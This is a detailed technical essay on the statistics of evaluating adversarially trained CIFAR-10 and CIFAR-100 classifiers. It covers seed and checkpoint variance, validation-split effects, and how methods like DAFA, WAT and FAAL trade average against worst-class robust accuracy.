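The difference is significant if the two models disagree on fewer than about 219 images. The number of disagreements is hard to guess but easy to compute from both models' per-image records. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that a paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than an unpaired one (range 1.33 to 5.39). If the median also held for these two image classifiers, the difference would be about 2.1 standard errors and just significant.

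Comparing two models on the class where the baseline did worst favours the new method, because the baseline's low accuracy on that class is partly due to chance, which may not have affected the new model as much. Choosing the class in advance avoids this bias, as does choosing it on half of the test set and testing on the other half. If the two models have different worst classes, McNemar's test doesn't apply to the difference between their worst-class accuracies. The evaluator can instead use the bootstrap, drawing the same images for both models in each round and recording the difference between their worst-class accuracies. Both methods compare two trained models and don't account for the variation that new training runs would add.

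A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two models are equally robust. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tests for equality separately, by requiring the 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely within 3 points of zero. With a standard error of 2.1 points, the interval would extend 3.4 points either way, so two CIFAR-10 models would fail this test even if their worst-class accuracies were identical. With the paired standard error of 1.4 points, it would extend only 2.3 points, and they would pass.

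## Variation across attack seeds, training seeds, checkpoints and validation splits

Papers usually make claims about training methods, not single models, and each run of the same method produces a different model. The table gives rough standard deviations for CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

| What changes | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack seed | 0.02 or less | Probably under 0.2 |
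| Training seed | 0.1 to 0.2 | About 1, partly due to the checkpoint |
| Checkpoint, within five neighbouring epochs | About 0.2 | 1 to 2 |
| The same, with weight averaging | 0.1 or less | 0.4 or less |
| Validation split | Unknown | Unknown |

### Attack seed

AutoAttack picks random starting points, and Square Attack also chooses its patches at random, so two runs on the same model can break slightly different images. Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation with four attack seeds on four models:

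| Test set and threat model | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation | The same in images | Time per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 1.6 | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 78.80% | 0.000 points | 0 | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 1.8 | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet sample, ℓ∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 0.5 | 1.6 hours |

*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) reports a similar variation of 0.01 over three AutoAttack runs on an undefended RobustBench model. The software version matters more than the seed, since Croce and colleagues saw clean accuracy on the ImageNet sample change by up to 0.16 points (eight images) between versions of PyTorch and its image library.

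Neither paper breaks the variation down by class, but the averages limit how large it can be. The random choices for one image have almost no bearing on the next, so the variances of the class counts add up to the variance of the total. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, no class can therefore have a standard deviation above 1.6 images, or 0.16 points. If the variation is spread evenly over the ten classes, each has about 0.05 points. On CIFAR-100 an even spread gives about 0.2 points per class, but a single image moves a class by a full point, so the worst class could occasionally change from 2% to 1%. (A standard deviation from four runs is itself imprecise, so these limits are approximate.)

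An evaluator who runs several attack seeds should combine the results image by image, as with different attacks, rather than average them. For most models, the time is better used attacking a second trained model.

### Training seed

Average robust accuracy hardly depends on the training seed, which sets the initial weights, the order of the images and their random augmentations. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with standard adversarial training and five times with its own method. Under 100 steps of PGD, standard adversarial training averaged 52.6% with a standard deviation of 0.18 points, and the paper's method averaged 54.91% with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The 2.3-point gap between the methods is far larger than either standard deviation.

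Average robust accuracy over a group of classes can be as stable across runs as the average over all classes. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) used a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. Over five runs, robust accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of 0.15 points for all classes and 0.11 for the rare ones. This result doesn't extend to the worst class, because the rare classes are a fixed group in which gains in some classes can offset losses in others.

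The best evidence on how worst-class robust accuracy varies comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), who introduced DAFA, a method that raises robustness on hard classes and lowers it mainly on the classes they resemble. They trained ResNet-18 networks with three seeds per method and tested each network at five epochs, usually the last five, "effectively averaging over 15 models". They used Adaptive Auto Attack, a different ensemble from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had a robust accuracy of 49.80 ± 0.18% on average and 21.31 ± 1.19% on the worst class.

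The second standard deviation is 6.6 times the first. If the ten classes varied equally and independently, a single class would vary 3.2 times as much as the average (the square root of ten). The larger ratio suggests that accuracy shifts between classes from run to run. When the boundary between cats and dogs is a little further from the cats in one run, cat accuracy rises by about as much as dog accuracy falls, and the average barely changes. This fits another result in the same paper, that attacked cat images are mostly classified as similar classes such as dog.

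Certified robustness can vary far more across training seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds, and a gap of 83% between the highest and lowest. Certified robustness measures what a verifier can prove about a model, so these results don't imply similar variation under AutoAttack.

### What the ± covers

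Lee and colleagues do not define their ±. It could be the standard deviation of three seed means, of all 15 results, or of five checkpoints from one run, and each would affect a comparison differently. The published digits narrow these possibilities.

The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 class is always a multiple of 0.1 percentage points, so the mean of five such accuracies is a multiple of 0.02. The TRADES mean of 21.31 is not a multiple of 0.02, so it can't be the average of five checkpoints from one run, but it could be the average of 15 models.

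The ± could still be the standard deviation of either three seed means or all 15 pooled results. Lee and colleagues report 16 different standard deviations for worst-class robust accuracy in their tests of other architectures and settings on CIFAR-10. These range from 0.74 to 1.64 points and scatter by about 20% around their mean. Standard deviations estimated from three independent numbers would scatter by about 52%, and those estimated from 15 by about 19%, so the ± was most likely calculated from all 15 results. Neighbouring epochs of one run also seem to differ about as much as separate runs do, because otherwise the 15 results would not behave like 15 independent ones.

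The paper doesn't follow this rule everywhere. On CIFAR-100, where class accuracies are whole percentages, it reports a worst-class accuracy of 1.87 ± 0.19% for WAT. Whole numbers with a mean of 1.87 have a standard deviation of at least 0.34, so the 0.19 must be the spread of averages. For example, three seed means of 2.0, 2.0 and 1.6 would give 1.87 ± 0.19.

### Why weight averaging shrinks the ±

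Weight averaging keeps a running mean of the model's weights during training and evaluates that mean. The usual form is an exponential moving average:

$$\bar\theta_t=\alpha\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

Here θₜ is the model's weights after step t, and α, slightly below 1, sets how slowly the mean moves. Lee and colleagues tested this in the training set-up used for CFA, with these results on CIFAR-10:

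| Method | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | 48.91 ± 0.18 | 20.42 ± 1.69 |
| TRADES with weight averaging | 50.62 ± 0.10 | 22.16 ± 0.41 |
| CFA without weight averaging | 49.82 ± 0.22 | 22.58 ± 1.72 |
| CFA with its own selective averaging | 50.78 ± 0.05 | 27.62 ± 0.04 |
| DAFA | 48.36 ± 0.18 | 29.68 ± 0.77 |
| DAFA with weight averaging | 50.63 ± 0.03 | 29.95 ± 0.11 |

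Averaging the weights lowers the ± for two reasons. Suppose the weights fluctuate randomly around a stable point, the average is updated once per epoch with α = 0.9, and accuracy responds roughly linearly to small changes in the weights. Averaging cancels part of the fluctuation, which reduces its standard deviation to √((1 − α)/(1 + α)), or 23% of the original. Each average also keeps 90% of the previous one, so five in a row are nearly the same model. Together, these effects cut the standard deviation across five neighbouring checkpoints about tenfold, although the fluctuation itself falls only about fourfold. Averaging would not reduce any lasting difference between two training runs.

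The digits of the reported means suggest that these CIFAR-10 figures mostly describe neighbouring epochs. Lee and colleagues give 16 worst-class means, eight on clean images and eight under attack. Fifteen of them are multiples of 0.02, as means over five checkpoints must be. Means over 15 models would be multiples of 0.02 only about a third of the time, so the chance of seeing at least 15 such multiples among 16 means would be less than one in a million. The drop from 1.69 to 0.41 is therefore weak evidence of whether different seeds agree.

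STL-10, another ten-class photograph collection, provides a partial check. It has only 5,000 training images. With 800 test images per class, the TRADES mean of 5.51 ± 0.51% can't come from five checkpoints, so it must include more than one run. Weight averaging gave 6.97 ± 0.68%, so the ± did not shrink. This is what would happen if averaging stabilised each run but left the runs different from one another, though one small dataset can't settle the matter.

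Lee and colleagues copied the CFA result, 27.62 ± 0.04%, into their main comparison, next to 28.55 ± 1.30% for WAT. The ± values probably measure different things, so the roughly 30-fold difference between them may not mean that CFA is more reproducible. Weight averaging is still useful, since it raised both accuracies for TRADES and makes the choice of final epoch matter much less.

### Is DAFA's worst class better than WAT's?

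In the main comparison, DAFA's worst-class robust accuracy is 30.53 ± 1.04%, against 28.55 ± 1.30% for WAT. Taking each ± as the ordinary standard deviation of three seed results gives

$$t=\frac{30.53-28.55}{\sqrt{(1.30^2+1.04^2)/3}}=\frac{1.98}{0.96}\approx 2.1$$

Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances, has only about 3.8 degrees of freedom here. The p-value is 0.11 and the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.7 to 4.7 points, so three seeds per method are not enough to establish the lead.

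The answer depends on what the ± means. The rounded CIFAR-100 figures are consistent with a standard deviation that divides by the number of results, n, rather than n − 1, and the last two rows correct for this.

| What the ± describes | Standard error of the difference | t | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three seed results, ordinary formula | 0.96 points | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| 15 pooled results that vary only between seeds | 1.18 points | 1.7 | 0.17 |
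| 15 pooled results that are all independent | 0.44 points | 4.5 | Below 0.001 |

The scatter of the standard deviations suggested that the last row applies, but this evidence is indirect, and five checkpoints of one run are rarely fully independent. DAFA probably does have the higher worst-class robust accuracy. The three seed means for each method would show which row applies and would fit on one line of an appendix.

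Seed variation is unlikely to explain the difference in average robust accuracy between DAFA (49.05 ± 0.14%) and WAT (46.30 ± 0.27%). The difference is 2.75 points, which is nearly 13 standard errors even if all the variation is between seeds (p ≈ 0.001).

With a seed standard deviation of 1.2 points, detecting a true 2-point difference in the worst class four times out of five takes about seven seeds per method. A 1-point difference takes more than 20. Many published gains are of that size and come from a single run. Li and Liu report 30.1% for WAT's worst class under AutoAttack and 29.2% for cost-sensitive learning, without error bars. The 0.9-point lead is smaller than the ± that Lee and colleagues later found for WAT alone. (WAT's lead in average accuracy, 46.04% to 40.32%, is much safer.)

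Three seeds can be too few to establish even an 11-point gap. Pethick and colleagues report worst-class accuracies, apparently on clean images, of 57.47 ± 5.06% for standard adversarial training and 68.43 ± 1.21% for CFOL, their method for strengthening weak classes. Welch's test gives p ≈ 0.06 for this difference because standard adversarial training varies so much from run to run.

### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

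Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images tends to peak soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then decline, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting, and it happens because the network increasingly fits the attacked training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones. In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually levels off instead if training continues for too long.

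The length of training therefore affects the result. Lee and colleagues' own schedule cuts the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105 and stops at 110, before much overfitting can happen. The CFA set-up cuts it at epochs 100 and 150, and Lee and colleagues measured the five checkpoints after the second cut. TRADES had 48.91% robust and 84.08% clean accuracy at that point, compared with 49.80% and 82.04% on the short schedule. The lower robust accuracy and higher clean accuracy are what we would expect from overfitting, although the set-ups may differ in other ways too.

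Papers report accuracy for the "best" checkpoint, the last one, or both. The gap between the two shows how much the method depends on stopping at the right time. Choosing the best checkpoint on the test images biases its reported accuracy upwards.

The table shows how far the best checkpoint would exceed the typical one, on average, if robust accuracy had levelled off and the remaining checkpoints differed only by random fluctuation. The calculation uses standard deviations of 0.18 points for average robust accuracy and 1.2 points for worst-class robust accuracy.

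| Checkpoints to choose from | Gain in average robust accuracy | Gain in worst-class robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 0.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 0.4 points | 2.7 points |

Neighbouring checkpoints are partly alike, so the real gains would be somewhat smaller. Even so, choosing among ten checkpoints by worst-class accuracy could produce almost all of the 2-point gap between WAT and DAFA. Choosing by average accuracy would inflate the results much less.

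Some of the gain may carry over to new images, but it would still be wrong to credit it to the training method when the baseline's checkpoint was not chosen the same way. For clean accuracy, the gain from picking a lucky model seems mostly not to carry over. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites work by Jordan in 2023, in which seeds that did well on one set of test data did no better on a second, with a correlation of only 3.1%. It is an open question whether the same holds for the worst class under attack. This would be easy to test by choosing the checkpoint on half the test images and measuring its worst-class accuracy on the other half.

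Reporting the highest average from one checkpoint and the highest worst-class accuracy from another is worse still, since no single model has both.

The safe options are to fix the checkpoint in advance or to choose it on a validation split. In one comparison, Pethick and colleagues stop every method according to worst-class accuracy on held-out images. Lee and colleagues average five checkpoints at a fixed point in the schedule, so they have no checkpoint to choose. However, when they run other people's methods, they report the hyperparameter settings with the highest worst-class robust accuracy. This probably favours the baselines, so it makes DAFA's lead more credible.

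A validation split of typical size can't identify the best checkpoint for the worst class. With 300 images per class, a robust accuracy of 25% has a standard error of 2.5 points, about twice the fluctuation between checkpoints. The split can still detect a serious decline from overfitting, because average robust accuracy over all 3,000 images has a standard error of only 0.9 points.

### Methods that train on a validation split

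For three of the fairness methods, the validation split is part of the training procedure, so the images in it influence the finished model.

| Method | How the split is made | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRL (Fair Robust Learning) | 300 training images per class | Class weights and the size of the training attack for each class |
| WAT | 300 training images per class on CIFAR-10, 30 on CIFAR-100 | Class weights and the choice of final model |
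| CFA | A script creates it before training | When to average the weights, and possibly the settings for each class |

On CIFAR-10, 300 images are 6% of each class's training data. DAFA keeps these images for training because it computes its class weights from the model's outputs on training images.

Accounts differ slightly on how CFA uses the validation split. Zhang and colleagues say that it uses the split to decide whether to average the weights, and bases the class settings on the previous epoch. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* says that validation accuracy also determines the class settings. The code for *Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example command with a threshold of 0.2. A threshold makes training sensitive to small differences, because a checkpoint that scores just above it on one split enters the average but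 could be left out on another.

In FRL, Xu and colleagues increase a class's weight when its validation error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 points. The standard error for one class is about half that tolerance, so a class near the tolerance could get extra weight on one validation split but not on another.

WAT may be more sensitive still, because its errors accumulate. After t epochs, the weight of class k is proportional to

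$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}L_k^{\mathrm{val}}(f^{i})\Big)$$

where L is the class's loss on the validation split, fⁱ is the model after epoch i, and η controls how strongly the weights react. Li and Liu's main results use η = 0.1 and 100 epochs. The same 300 images determine the loss every time, so if they happen to be harder than usual, the error doesn't average out. Suppose the losses of single images have a standard deviation of 1. The class's mean loss then has a standard error of about 0.06. An error of that size in every epoch adds up to 0.1 × 100 × 0.06 = 0.6 in the exponent, which multiplies the class's weight by about 1.8 relative to the others.

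When Li and Liu raised one class's share of the TRADES loss from 0.05 to 0.15, worst-class robust accuracy rose by 23.1% and the average fell by 0.09%. Raising the share further to 0.25 lowered both.

Li and Liu's published results do not show how much they would change with a different validation split. Repeating a run with new training seeds may not show this either if every run reads the same saved split, which CFA's separate script makes easy to do. Drawing a new split with each training seed requires no extra runs and makes the reported ± include variation from both the seed and the split. Papers should also publish the image indices of each split so that others can reproduce a particular model.

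### Averaging before or after taking the minimum

With several runs, there are two ways to summarise the worst class, and they give different results. Suppose that cats and deer are the two weakest classes in both of two runs:

| | Cat | Deer | Worst class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1 | 22% | 26% | 22% |
| Run 2 | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Mean | 24.5% | 23.5% | 21.5% |

The mean of the two worst-class accuracies is 21.5%. Averaging each class first and then taking the lower mean gives 23.5%, although neither run produced a model whose worst class was that good. For any set of runs r and classes k,

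$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\min_k \mathrm{RA}_{k}^{(r)}\ \le\ \min_k\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathrm{RA}_{k}^{(r)}$$

The two sides are equal only if the same class is the worst, or tied for worst, in every run. If two classes have the same long-run accuracy and each varies independently by 1.2 points between runs, the left side is lower by about 0.7 points on average. If one class gains exactly what the other loses, the average difference is almost 1 point.

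The left side gives the expected accuracy of a single model's weakest class, which is what someone who will train and deploy one model needs. The right side identifies the class with the lowest average accuracy across models. A paper that averages over seeds or epochs should say whether it does so before or after taking the minimum over classes, because this choice alone can make two papers' results differ by a point.

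Li and Liu's rule for choosing WAT's final model has the same problem. As written, it finds each class's lowest validation loss over all epochs, then takes the highest of these losses. Their guarantee for the worst class bounds the same quantity. But different classes can reach their minimum at different epochs. If cats have a loss of 0.8 and deer 0.6 at one epoch, and the reverse at another, the rule gives 0.6, although the worst class has a loss of 0.8 at both epochs. Comparing checkpoints by their highest class loss avoids this.

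## Comparing two methods on average and worst-class accuracy

Most training methods that raise worst-class robust accuracy lower the average. Comparing two such methods requires both numbers for each, and often one method has the higher average while the other has the higher worst-class accuracy. How much the average falls depends on how a method strengthens the weakest class and which other classes lose robustness.

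### How training methods raise the worst class

All these methods put more emphasis on weak classes during training. Some give images from these classes more weight in the loss or sample them more often. Others attack these images with larger perturbations during training, so the model learns to classify a wider range of altered images correctly.

| Method | What changes for each class | What decides the change | How often |
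| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRL | Loss weight and attack size | Errors on a validation split | Every epoch |
| WAT | Loss weight | Validation losses added up over epochs | Every epoch |
| CFOL | How often training draws the class | Losses on the images drawn so far | Every step |
| FAAL | Loss weight | Margins in the current batch | Every batch |
| CFA | Attack size and strength of regularisation | Results of the previous epoch | Every epoch |
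| DAFA | Loss weight and attack size | Similarity between classes | Once, after epoch 70 |

FAAL adds a step between the attack and the weight update of ordinary adversarial training. For each class c, it averages the margin mₖ over the attacked images in the batch, where the margin is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class. It then solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,m_k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(u,w)\le\tau,\quad \sum_k w_k=1,\quad w_k\ge 0$$

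where u gives every class the same weight. The solution is the least favourable mixture of classes within a limited distance of the even one, and FAAL trains on the batch with those weights. With τ = 0, this is ordinary adversarial training. Without any limit, all the weight would go to a single class, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such unrestricted worst-case training often did no better than the ordinary kind. Their usual setting for CIFAR-10 is τ = 0.5, which lets one class take at most about 57% of the weight instead of its even share of 10%.

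DAFA starts from a different explanation of why some classes are weak. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, cats had the lowest robust accuracy of five classes when the other four were also animals, and the highest when the other four were planes, ships, trucks and cars, even though the cat images were the same. If a class is weak mainly because it resembles other classes, the robustness it needs should come from those classes rather than from the easiest ones.

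After 70 epochs of normal training, DAFA computes pᵢ(j), the average probability that the model gives to class j on attacked images of class i. A high pᵢ(i) means that class i is easy, and a high pᵢ(j) means that i resembles j. The weight of class i is

$$W_i=1+\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{p_i(i)<p_j(j)\}\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)-\mathbf{1}\{p_i(i)>p_j(j)\}\,p_j(i)\,p_i(i)\Big)$$

In every pair of classes, the harder one gains exactly what the easier one loses, and the amount is larger if the two are similar. Suppose there are three classes with these average probabilities:

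| True class | Cat | Dog | Ship | Weight with λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.32 |
| Dog | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Ship | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Cats gain 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 in weight from dogs and 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 from ships. Dogs gain 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 from ships. Although ships are easier, dogs end up with the lowest weight because the model confuses cats with dogs. A method based only on difficulty would have moved the most weight away from ships.

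DAFA then uses the weight twice in the TRADES loss:

$$W_y\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le W_y\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

In the example, the training attack would have a radius of 10.6/255 for cats and 6.4/255 for dogs, instead of 8/255 for both. The test attack stays at 8/255 for every class.

Most of the gain comes from the weight on the cross-entropy term. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues raised TRADES's worst-class robust accuracy from 21.3% to 28.1% with that weight alone, to 23.6% with the class-specific radius alone, and to 30.5% with both. However, adding the radius to standard adversarial training instead of TRADES lowered worst-class accuracy from 18.3% to 15.2%. They suggest this happens because standard adversarial training doesn't use the unaltered images, so the model can assign the area around them to other classes. Clean accuracy on the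 worst class also fell by almost 10 points, which fits that explanation.

The newer methods use variations of the same techniques. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* also uses worst-case optimisation to choose class weights. Zhao and colleagues' method trains a network on a teacher model's output probabilities, which it makes sharper for hard classes than for easy ones.

### A larger training radius for every class

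DAFA enlarges the training attack only for hard classes. Enlarging it for all classes can have the opposite effect. Ma, Wang and Liu, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained networks with standard adversarial training at four radii and tested them all at 16/255, twice the usual radius. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step:

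| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average | Variance between classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 0.012 |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% | 0.024 |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% | 0.032 |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% | 0.039 |

Average accuracy rises by 12 points, but accuracy on cats, the weakest class, falls by 4. Anyone who tuned the training radius for average accuracy would have lowered accuracy on cats without noticing. Ma and colleagues also prove that, for a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes, the variance between classes grows with the training radius if the spread of the two classes meets a certain condition.

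The trend is less clear under stronger attacks. With 20 steps of PGD, the average rises from 3.3% to 23.9% and the variance from 0.0007 to 0.0154. The standard deviation therefore grows from under 3 points to about 12, but relative to the average it falls from about 0.8 to 0.5. At an average of 3.3%, most classes are close to zero and can't differ much. Under FGSM, the relative standard deviation rises from 0.39 to 0.48, but FGSM is a weak attack and its figures are loose upper bounds. Ma and colleagues give per-class figures only for FGSM in this comparison, so it's unclear whether cats also lose robustness under a strong attack.

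### Reading results as pairs

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both average and worst-class accuracy and better on at least one of them. Someone who cares only about these two numbers should prefer the dominant model, however they weight them. If each model is better on one number, choosing between them means trading average accuracy against worst-class accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment contains both cases. They fine-tuned each of four adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 models with FRL for 80 epochs and with FAAL for two. They set FRL's tolerance for how far a class may fall behind to 5 or 7 points. AWP is the weight perturbation that TRADES-AWP uses. Each cell gives average, then worst-class, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

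| Starting model | Before | FRL, 5 points | FRL, 7 points | FAAL | FAAL with AWP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 52.46 / 24.4 | 46.97 / 33.1 | 49.60 / 31.7 | 50.81 / 35.7 | 52.47 / 36.9 |
| TRADES | 52.51 / 23.2 | 49.97 / 35.4 | 51.30 / 34.6 | 50.91 / 35.3 | 52.45 / 35.4 |
| MART | 50.95 / 22.0 | 49.19 / 31.7 | 47.78 / 30.3 | 48.63 / 34.0 | 50.31 / 36.4 |
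| TRADES-AWP | 56.18 / 25.8 | 46.50 / 27.7 | 46.53 / 28.6 | 49.87 / 30.6 | 53.93 / 37.0 |

In the first row, FRL with a tolerance of 5 points raises worst-class accuracy by 8.7 points but lowers average accuracy by 5.5 points. FAAL with AWP improves on the starting model in both measures, raising worst-class accuracy by 12.5 points and average accuracy by 0.01 points.

That 0.01 points is one image in 10,000, less than another attack seed could change. In the TRADES row, the average is six images lower after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model does not dominate under the strict definition, although the practical result is the same. A more sensible rule is to fix a margin in advance, such as half a point, and ignore smaller losses. By that rule, FAAL with AWP dominates the starting model in the first two rows but not in the last two, where average accuracy falls by 0.6 and 2.3 points.

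A method that is better on both average and worst-class robust accuracy can still be worse on a third measure, such as clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the first model with FAAL and AWP raised its worst-class robust accuracy by 12.5 points but lowered its clean accuracy from 86.07% to 85.47%. The loss is small by comparison, but anyone who cares about accuracy on unaltered images still has to weigh it against the gain.

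The version of FAAL in the first row changes the class weights and adds AWP, so both could contribute to its 12.5-point gain in worst-class accuracy. Without AWP, FAAL still raises worst-class accuracy by 11.3 points, but average accuracy falls by 1.65 points. Adding AWP restores the average and raises worst-class accuracy by another 1.2 points. The class weights therefore probably account for most of the worst-class gain, while AWP keeps the average from falling. For the TRADES-AWP model, however, FAAL alone raises worst-class accuracy by 4.8 points, and adding AWP raises it by another 6.4.

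Neither calculation replaces the missing control, a model fine-tuned for two epochs with AWP and equal class weights. If that model's average accuracy rose by a point or two, it would mean that FAAL's class weights lower average accuracy and AWP offsets the loss. The comparison with FRL has the same weakness, since FRL was trained without AWP. Without AWP, FAAL dominates both versions of FRL for the first and last starting models, but the results are mixed for TRADES and MART. In every row, FAAL has the advantage of fine-tuning for two epochs, compared with 80 for FRL.

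### When neither model dominates

No neutral calculation can rank two models in a trade, because the answer depends on how much the worst class matters. Suppose that a share a of attacked images comes from the model's worst class and the rest come at random from all classes. The expected accuracy under attack is then

$$V(a)=(1-a)\,\mathrm{RA}+a\,\mathrm{RA}_{\text{worst}}$$

If one model has an average that is d points higher and the other has a worst class that is e points higher, they are equally good at

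$$a=\frac{d}{d+e}$$

For the first row of the fine-tuning table, excluding FAAL, the starting model is best if a is below 28%, FRL with a tolerance of 7 points is best between 28% and 65%, and FRL with a tolerance of 5 points is best above 65%. A paper can report these break-even values and let readers choose their own value of a.

Most of these methods also have a setting that moves a model along the trade, so a single pair of numbers describes only one point on a curve. These are Lee and colleagues' results for DAFA at four values of λ:

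| λ | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES without DAFA | 49.80% | 21.31% |
| 0.5 | 49.52% | 26.07% |
| 1.0 | 49.05% | 30.53% |
| 1.5 | 48.36% | 32.00% |
| 2.0 | 47.39% | 29.27% |

The first increase of 0.5 in λ lowers average accuracy by 0.3 points and raises worst-class accuracy by 4.8 points. Going from λ = 1.0 to λ = 1.5 lowers the average by 0.7 points and raises the worst class by a further 1.5. At λ = 2.0 both accuracies fall, presumably because another class has become the weakest, so λ = 1.0 and λ = 1.5 each dominate λ = 2.0.

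Li and Liu's WAT has a similar trade-off. Under AutoAttack, raising its setting η from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers average accuracy from 47.05% to 46.04% and raises worst-class accuracy from 28.1% to 30.1%. Raising η further to 0.5 lowers the average by another 2.1 points and raises the worst class by only one. CFOL has a setting for the share of training images drawn evenly from all classes. Under PGD, Pethick and colleagues got 51.1% on average and 27.2% on the worst class with 90% drawn evenly, and 50.1% and 30.8% with 50%.

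Comparing two methods at their default settings can make a difference in settings look like a difference between the methods. It is fairer to tune both methods to about the same average robust accuracy on validation images and then compare their worst-class accuracy. Readers can make roughly the same comparison themselves when papers report results at several settings.

### The score ρ

Li and Liu proposed a single score for such comparisons. Write A and W for the baseline's average and worst-class accuracy, and A′ and W′ for those of the new method. Then

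$$\rho=\frac{W'-W}{W}-\frac{A-A'}{A}$$

ρ is the relative gain on the worst class minus the relative loss on average, and higher is better. Li and Liu wanted to use it in place of the variance between classes, which can favor a method with low average accuracy. In their tests under an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, cost-sensitive learning had by far the lowest variance but also the lowest average accuracy, at 41.6% compared with 50.4% for TRADES. Its ρ was 0.124, well below WAT's 0.326.

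For DAFA on CIFAR-10, with TRADES as the baseline, the calculation is

$$\rho=\frac{30.53-21.31}{21.31}-\frac{49.80-49.05}{49.80}=0.433-0.015\approx 0.42$$

Lee and colleagues report the same value, but the formula in their appendix has the wrong sign. It subtracts (A′ − A)/A, so lowering the average would raise a method's score, and DAFA would get 0.45. The error is easier to see for FRL, which lowers the average by 5 points. FRL's score is 0.11 both in their table and under Li and Liu's definition, but 0.32 under the printed formula. The table is therefore right, but anyone who uses the appendix formula will get different results.

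Li and Liu's paper also appears to contain a copying error. It lists WAT's ρ on clean images as 0.062 for both a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10, but the accuracies listed for the WideResNet give 0.134. Recomputing ρ from the two accuracies takes a minute and is worth doing before quoting it.

The more serious problem is that ρ contains a hidden choice of weights. One point on the worst class counts for as much as A/W points on average, so ranking methods by ρ is the same as ranking them by V(a) with

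$$a=\frac{A}{A+W}$$

The weight on the worst class is 70% for Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 baseline and 95% for their CIFAR-100 baseline, which has 25.60% average accuracy and 1.33% worst-class accuracy. These weights follow from how badly each baseline does on its worst class, not from a deliberate choice.

When the baseline worst-class accuracy is close to zero, small changes produce large values of ρ. DAFA's ρ is 0.73 on CIFAR-100 and 0.42 on CIFAR-10, although its worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only from 1.33% to 2.33%. With 100 test images per class, that gain amounts to one more correctly classified image, compared with about 92 more on CIFAR-10.

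Li and Liu's CIFAR-100 results for FRL's reweighting show how unstable ρ can be. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, worst-class accuracy rises from 1% to 2% and ρ is 0.900. Under AutoAttack, it stays at 1% and ρ is −0.105. The model is the same and its average accuracy falls by about 2.5 points under both attacks, so nearly all of the difference between an excellent score and a bad one comes from a single test image. ρ is undefined if the baseline's worst-class accuracy is 0%, as it was for standard adversarial training in Pethick and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test.

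The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of ρ. Lee and colleagues calculate ρ for WAT on STL-10 against two baselines, using the same WAT result of 26.98% average and 6.72% worst-class robust accuracy. ρ is −0.27 when the baseline is the TRADES model from their own set-up and 0.22 when it is a TRADES model trained in WAT's set-up.

### Why baselines from different papers don't match

Standard adversarial training of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about as common a baseline as there is. Three papers nevertheless report quite different results for it:

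| | Zhang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Pethick and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average robust accuracy | 47.38% | 48.65% | 46.35% |
| Worst-class robust accuracy | 12.90% | 18.27% | 12.60% |
| Network | PreAct ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Epochs | 200 | 110 | 200 |
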